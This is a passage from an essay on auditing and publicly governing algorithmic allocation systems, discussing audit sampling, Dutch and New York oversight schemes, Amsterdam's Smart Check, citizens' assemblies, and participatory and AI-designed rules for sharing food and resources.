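If the true breach rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no breach in 3,000 random cases is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. At any higher rate, the chance is smaller. An auditor who finds no breach can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Under a shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit after n random cases without a breach is about 3/n, so 300 cases would give a limit of about 1 in 100.

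A single breach among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. If she recognises only half the breaches she sees, a clean sample supports a limit of 1 in 500.

A rate below 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. In a programme the size of South Africa's distress grant, which has roughly 8 million recipients, it could mean up to 8,000 breaches. The sample is also weak evidence about small groups. If people on home ventilators make up 1% of customers, the sample will include only about 30 of them, and even if the auditor finds no breach among those 30, the rate for the whole group could still be almost 1 in 10. The auditor should take a separate, larger sample from any group that could suffer serious harm.

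She also has to choose the cases herself. If the agency picks the files, the calculation means nothing, however many it provides.

### The Netherlands Court of Audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's independent state auditor, published a framework for auditing algorithms in 2021 and applied it to nine government algorithms in 2022. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over the algorithms' performance.

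The audit covered only nine algorithms, so it can't show how many government systems are faulty. It also looked mainly at whether organisations had proper controls, rather than rerunning decisions to see who lost out. But it showed that an outside body could examine very different systems, from simple rules to trained models, against a single list of requirements.

In 2024 the Court asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half. Only 5%, or about 22 systems, were in the public register. Many of the rest probably did minor office work, so ministries had less reason to register them first. Still, anyone relying on the register then would have missed nearly all the reported systems, as well as any the organisations forgot to report.

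### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a welfare model, far more carefully than most authorities do, and then abandoned it. The model flagged welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud so that an official could investigate them. It used 15 facts about each applicant and excluded gender, nationality and age. The city later gave journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw access to the project, and they published their investigation in 2025.

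Before the launch, the city's tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, even though it didn't use nationality. The developers changed how much each past case counted in training, which largely removed the difference. In 2023 the city ran the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch citizens, and women more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding problems.

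Some of the new bias may have been due to chance, because a three-month pilot produces few wrong flags in each group to compare. But the city couldn't assume that, and it had no gain in accuracy to justify the risk. It ended the project late that year.

The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had opposed Smart Check from early on. Its members feared discrimination and objected to treating applicants with suspicion. Better test results couldn't have resolved the second objection, because even a model that flags every group at the same rate can be a poor use of money that could have helped people apply correctly.

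The city stopped when the pilot gave poor results, not because the council objected, so it is unclear what would have happened if the model had been accurate. Stopping was also easy because caseworkers still knew how to do the job and the old process was available. An authority that had already dismissed its caseworkers would have found it much harder to act on the same evidence.

### New York's Local Law 144

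New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of each sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

However, the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. The employer makes this assessment itself and doesn't have to tell anyone the result. A company that says its recruiters also read every CV can therefore decide that it needs no audit.

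In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because a missing report might mean that the employer had ignored the duty, had decided it was exempt, or did not use such software. The city also has difficulty identifying violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

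An aid agency could avoid a similar duty by describing its score as advice to caseworkers, even if they almost always follow it. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the duty to any software that affects whether a household keeps its water, power or food aid, however the agency describes it. They could also require an agency that claims an exemption to publish a signed statement of its reasons. A regulator could then find and punish false statements.

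### Who appoints, pays and sanctions

| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register | Nobody outside reviews the records | The body that writes them | No formal penalty |
| Dutch register | Each body describes its own algorithms | The same body | Pressure from parliament |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | The Court chooses what to audit | The state | A public report, but no order to stop |
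| Smart Check | The city | The city | The city can end the project |
| Local Law 144 | The employer or its supplier | The employer or its supplier | A fine for having no audit, but none under this law for a biased result |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* and SyRI | A judge, once somebody sues | The claimants and the state | A ruling that the method or law is unlawful |

Auditors who depend on the audited company for their next contract have a reason to be lenient, even when they are legally independent. The Court of Audit doesn't have this problem, but it has to persuade ministers to act on what it finds. Amsterdam had the power to stop its model, but it could also have set the results aside and continued with the model.

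For electricity and water, an existing utility regulator could fill most of these gaps. It could choose the auditor, fund the audits through a levy on all utilities, and order a utility to use its fallback state until the auditor had checked the repairs. At 10 cents a year for each of 5 million customers, the levy would raise $500,000, which should pay for several audits. Food aid is harder, because the agency that runs the programme often belongs to the same government that would appoint the auditor. A state audit office that reports to parliament is probably the best choice there, if it also gets the power to suspend refusals while an agency corrects a serious fault.

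## How the public can set the priorities

Residents may object to a utility's rules even if an audit confirms that its software followed them. In the earlier two-district example, planners set the harm of each lost unit at 10 in district A and 4 in B, so the software assigned the whole shortage to B. An official who reviews the plan every evening will find no mistake in it. If she overrides it one day, the software will propose the same split the next, because the harm in B is still set at 4.

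### Choices made before the review

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, management professor Santoro (2026) calls reliance on this kind of reviewer the "oversight fallacy". Santoro argues that many troubling results come from systems that work as designed. By the time a reviewer sees a result, somebody has already chosen the objective, the data and the trade-offs, and the reviewer may not know what those choices were.

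He illustrates this with an invented city platform that manages traffic, energy, policing and budgets together. Once the city lets it set its own intermediate goals, investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. Patrols go where the police have recorded the most incidents, so they record even more there. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain how the system settled the trade-offs. Residents complain to their politicians, but the decisions that mattered came earlier, when the city designed and authorised the system.

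Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as bad data, from political ones, such as failing to decide which communities should have priority. This helps explain the results in Allegheny County, his example. Screeners there caught many wrong risk scores, so a late review can correct administrative errors. But a screener who thought the software was predicting the wrong thing couldn't change that by rejecting one score. The argument is strong for objectives and weights, and much weaker for factual mistakes like the car wrongly attributed to Bismillah Bee's husband.

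His remedy is to set limits before a system starts, including what it may optimise, which data it may use and when it must hand a case to a person. These limits are sensible, but somebody has to choose them, and residents have no more reason to accept a supplier's limits than its weights. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) separates a government's ability to act from its legitimacy, the basis on which it can justify its authority. A better forecast of B's demand improves the government's ability to act, but it doesn't give anyone the right to value B's electricity at 4.

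### Individual consent and a collective mandate

Xcel's customers each agreed to let the utility control their thermostat. Individual consent works when a person can refuse without taking anything from somebody else or losing something essential. A rationing rule meets neither condition. When A and B are 30 units short, every unit A keeps comes out of B's supply. A rule that needed every household's agreement would never take effect, and the grid might fail while people argued.

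A rationing rule therefore needs a collective mandate, which is a decision by a body entitled to act for everyone the rule covers, including those who disagree. Those people must follow the rule but can campaign to change it. The mandate covers only what the body decided. A council that approved "efficient load management" has hardly authorised a weight of 4 for B, especially if no councillor knew the weight existed.

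Individual consent still matters for anything beyond the common rule, such as when a household agrees to give up more than its share in exchange for payment. A majority can't waive one family's guaranteed minimum or its right to a hearing, because those protections exist partly to restrain majorities.

### Who would decide, and whether it would bind

Several kinds of body could give a mandate, and they differ most in whether anyone has to obey them.

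| Proposal | Who decides | What they decide | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with an expiry date | Elected members | Order of priority, guaranteed minimums, main weights | Yes, until it expires |
| Decision on whether to use AI | State leaders, after an inclusive process | Whether software should do the job at all | Yes, if the law requires it before purchase |
| Standing civic board | A board that includes community members | Whether to suspend a system that is causing harm | Yes, for a limited time |
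| Citizens' assembly | Residents chosen by lot | Recommended priorities | Usually not |
| Participatory design | People involved in the service | The factors in the rule and their weights | Only if the organisation adopts the result |

A statute has the clearest mandate, and an expiry date makes politicians reconsider the rule once they know whom it has hurt, though their review may be cursory. The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave most of its temporary powers two years and required MPs to review them every six months. MPs approved them each time, the first time after a 90-minute debate. An expiry date would work better if the authority had to publish each group's losses before the vote. The law should also name the rule that applies if nobody renews it, because a utility will still have to ration after the statute lapses.

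*How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that too many American state leaders discuss how to use AI before they have decided whether it is appropriate at all. For many agencies, the question already comes late. In a 2024 survey, 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available. An agency can reject AI much more easily before it signs a contract than after it has dismissed its caseworkers.

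Engin and colleagues point out that a government also fails the public if it turns down a system that would clearly improve people's lives. Togo's phone model missed half of the poorest households, but a ban would probably have left the government choosing recipients by location, which missed more. A fair decision on whether to use AI has to compare it with what would happen without it.

The standing civic board in Mushkani's override proposal can pause a system but can't rewrite its objective. Local deliberation sets the thresholds for the board's intervention, so the public could have some influence before anything goes wrong. The groups that helped develop the proposal represented older people, people with disabilities and tenants in subsidised housing. Their leaders took part on behalf of the organisations, so a city adopting the idea would still need to hear from residents who don't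 belong to any such group.

### France's Citizens' Convention for Climate

France tested how much a citizens' assembly can achieve without binding powers. After protests that began over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron set up a convention of 150 people chosen by lot. They worked from October 2019 to June 2020 on ways to cut emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to a referendum or a vote in parliament, or to enact them directly by regulation.

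The members produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends, and said he accepted the rest. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of those. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, for example, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. A planned referendum on putting climate protection into the first article of the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. When the members met again in early 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals.

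Parliament, unlike the 150 citizens, was elected, so it was entitled to change their proposals. The president's promise was a mistake because it led the citizens to expect a power he couldn't give them. Ireland handled this better when a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. The recommendation wasn't binding either, but the government put a change to a referendum in 2018, and about two thirds of voters approved it.

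An assembly on power cuts would have a much narrower job than the French one. It might decide which services to protect and how low a household's supply may fall. A council could commit in advance to adopting any answer that met certain conditions, such as a maximum cost. If it made no such commitment, it should have to reply to each recommendation by a deadline and give reasons for any it rejected, as the UK government must when it departs from the Climate Change Committee's advice.

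### A rule for sharing donated food

Participatory design lets people work on the allocation formula. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) argues that the practice lacks shared principles, so calling a project participatory doesn't show how much power its participants had. The food-donation project in *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gave its participants quite a lot of power.

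412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose the recipient for each donation, and on a busy day each staff member had more than 100 donations to place. They often chose the most convenient recipient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food further could reach poorer people but would mean longer drives.

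Over a year, the researchers worked with three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). For each of 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, participants chose which should get the food. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the time since the last donation. A program then estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every session and compared their two models, ten chose the trained model as the one that represented them better, and five chose their own rule.

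When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives points for each place. With three recipients, first place earns 2 points, second 1 and third 0. Suppose one model ranks a shelter first, a pantry second and a school third, while another ranks the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. The pantry wins with 3 points, against 2 for the shelter and 1 for the school.

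Each person's model counted according to their role, and all but one of the participants who were asked thought it should. Lee and colleagues report that, on average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. This gave each staff member about 15 of every 100 votes and each person from a recipient organisation three. The split matters because the staff put much more weight on travel time and on when an organisation last received food, while the others weighted the factors more evenly.

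The researchers then ran the combined rule on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's actual decisions | The combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 is equal, 100 is all to one organisation) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that got the least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

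The rule spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, with slightly shorter drives. Choosing at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with an index of 32, but wouldn't have favoured poorer areas. In practice the gains might be smaller, because the system only suggests 12 organisations and a member of staff makes the final choice. A rerun of old donations also can't show whether each organisation would have accepted the food that day.

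These figures also don't show that participation caused the improvement. A single competent analyst using the same eight factors might have written an equally good rule, but the researchers didn't test that. *The Right to AI* (2025) suggests comparing participatory systems with non-participatory ones, which would show whether participation made the difference.

The better evidence for participation is what people learned. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. Most participants came to trust the charity more. Openness also had the benefit of showing one volunteer that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which made her trust the charity less.

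The way people are asked could change the priorities they give. One staff member focused on travel time when she compared pairs of options, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work, but her own scoring rule favoured poorer areas. In the end, she chose the model based on the pairs. An authority that asked residents in only one way might not realise that the other way would have produced different priorities, so it should probably use both and show people where their answers conflict.

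The people who would eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The participants who answered a demographic survey had an average household income of $65,700. These were reasonable limits for a first trial, but a government that pays benefits has its recipients' contact details and could invite them to take part.

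### Rules that won votes in a game

Software can also search for a rule that people will vote for. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried this at the AI company DeepMind. In their game, one of four players gets 10 coins each round and the other three get the same or fewer. Each player decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

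Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the others each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows how three familiar rules would divide the fund, and how the AI-designed rule did in votes against each of them across all the levels of inequality tested.

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each other player gets | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
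| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5 | 54.5% |

The team designed the rule by training simulated players to behave and vote like real ones, then training the AI to win the simulated players' votes. With real money at stake, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to use again. The AI's rule also won 63.3% of votes when it competed against people who had practised dividing the fund and earned £2 for every vote they received.

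The winning rule resembles the last one in the table, but it pays almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It therefore compensates players who start with few coins and penalises free riders. When the other three players had only 2 or 4 coins each, it got 47.4% of the vote against the last rule in the table, which is too close to half to show a preference.

The team also trained a rule on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. That rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest. The richest player soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up with less, and 57.2% of players preferred the original AI rule. The majority in this game had a practical reason not to exploit the minority, which could withhold its money, but a family that lives on food aid has no such leverage.

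*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that is closer to managing a shared resource. An AI hands out units from a pool of 200. Players keep some and return the rest, and the returned units grow by 40%. If the pool runs out, the game ends. The researchers trained the AI to maximise the total that players kept, so this time nobody's vote shaped the objective.

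Dividing the pool equally encouraged people to keep everything, and only 5% of games reached the last of the 40 rounds. Giving each player a share in proportion to what they had returned kept 60% of games going to the end, but none of those games ended with all four players still receiving a share. The AI kept 65% of games going, and more than half of those ended with all four players still receiving a share. The players' combined total was about two and a half times that under the proportional rule. When people returned nothing, the AI cut them off, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

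Because its policy was hard to explain, the researchers wrote a simple imitation. If R is the number of units in the pool, the software divides a fraction

w = (R/200)²²

of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. A full pool is shared equally. At 190 units, about a third of it is, and at 180 only a tenth. In one experiment this rule did about as well as the AI and left players more equal. A retrained AI later achieved a higher total but less equality, and players still preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked but told players only the AI's goal. Even so, it is encouraging for anyone who wants readable rules, since most of the benefit survived the translation into one line of arithmetic.

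A vote in such a game is better evidence of support than an opinion poll, because people had lived under both rules and their choice affected their pay. But the players, all from Britain and the United States, were competing for a few pounds, and losing couldn't leave anyone without food or power. They also chose between two rules the researchers gave them and couldn't propose a third. The simple rule would be terrible for food aid, because when supplies are low, it is least generous to people who contribute nothing. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and present their method as a way to find policies that elected representatives could consider.

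### Turnout, capture and emergencies

An open vote on priorities could easily attract few voters. Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, 10,000 of them in a well-organised suburb. If 40% of the suburb votes and 4% of everyone else does, the suburb casts 4,000 of the 7,600 votes and can decide who loses electricity. Choosing people by lot to set the priorities reduces this problem, provided the city pays them, covers childcare and replaces those who decline with similar people.

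*The Right to AI* warns that consulting people repeatedly with no visible result can cause "participation fatigue". Even in the food project, which paid $10 an hour, eight of the 23 participants dropped out after the early sessions when their jobs or schedules changed. An authority should therefore ask about a few important choices, such as the guaranteed minimum, and use the answers as it promised.

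Whoever writes the options can still control an assembly chosen by lot. A utility that offers residents three plans, all of which protect its largest customers, has already decided the main question. The assembly therefore needs its own budget for experts and the right to ask for a fourth plan. It also needs to keep priorities separate from facts. Residents can reasonably decide whether families with young children should have their lead pipes replaced first, but they can't determine by vote where those pipes are. In Flint, the mayor met a public demand by ordering crews to dig in every ward, but this left many lead pipes in the ground for longer.

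The public has to decide the order of priority beforehand, including what happens when supply can't cover every minimum, and leave officials to set the daily amounts. An assembly can't meet during a blackout, and quotas may need to change within days. Sri Lanka changed its fuel quotas six days after rationing began. Officials may still need to depart from the order in a crisis nobody foresaw. If they do, they should have to publish the change at once, and it should lapse within weeks unless elected members confirm it.

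### Minorities and people not yet born

A fair vote can still produce a rule that harms a minority. If 70% of the voters live in district A, they might vote to take all 30 units from B. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training a system to win votes carries the same danger, and suggest building protection for minorities into its objective. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a constraint is safer than a weight here, because B keeps its guaranteed minimum however the vote goes.

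A random draw can also leave out small groups. If 1% of customers depend on a ventilator at home, the chance that 150 people drawn at random include none of them is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. Reserving three seats for ventilator users would guarantee their inclusion, but they could still be outvoted 147 to 3. They also need a court or regulator that can strike down a rule that leaves them without enough power to live.

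People not yet born can't take part in setting priorities, and their interests matter most for carbon budgets. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can advise public bodies but can't block their decisions. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some groups of residents to plan as though they were living in 2060, and these groups tended to favour more ambitious long-term projects than the others. The exercise is cheap and worth copying, but participants still have their own present-day interests.

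Legal limits are probably stronger. In *Neubauer*, German judges protected the future freedom of young people already alive, and similar reasoning could help those born later. An expiry date does little for them, because a council can change an unfair rationing rule next year but can't take back carbon dioxide already emitted. A parliament could instead let a simple majority tighten a carbon budget and require a larger majority to loosen it.
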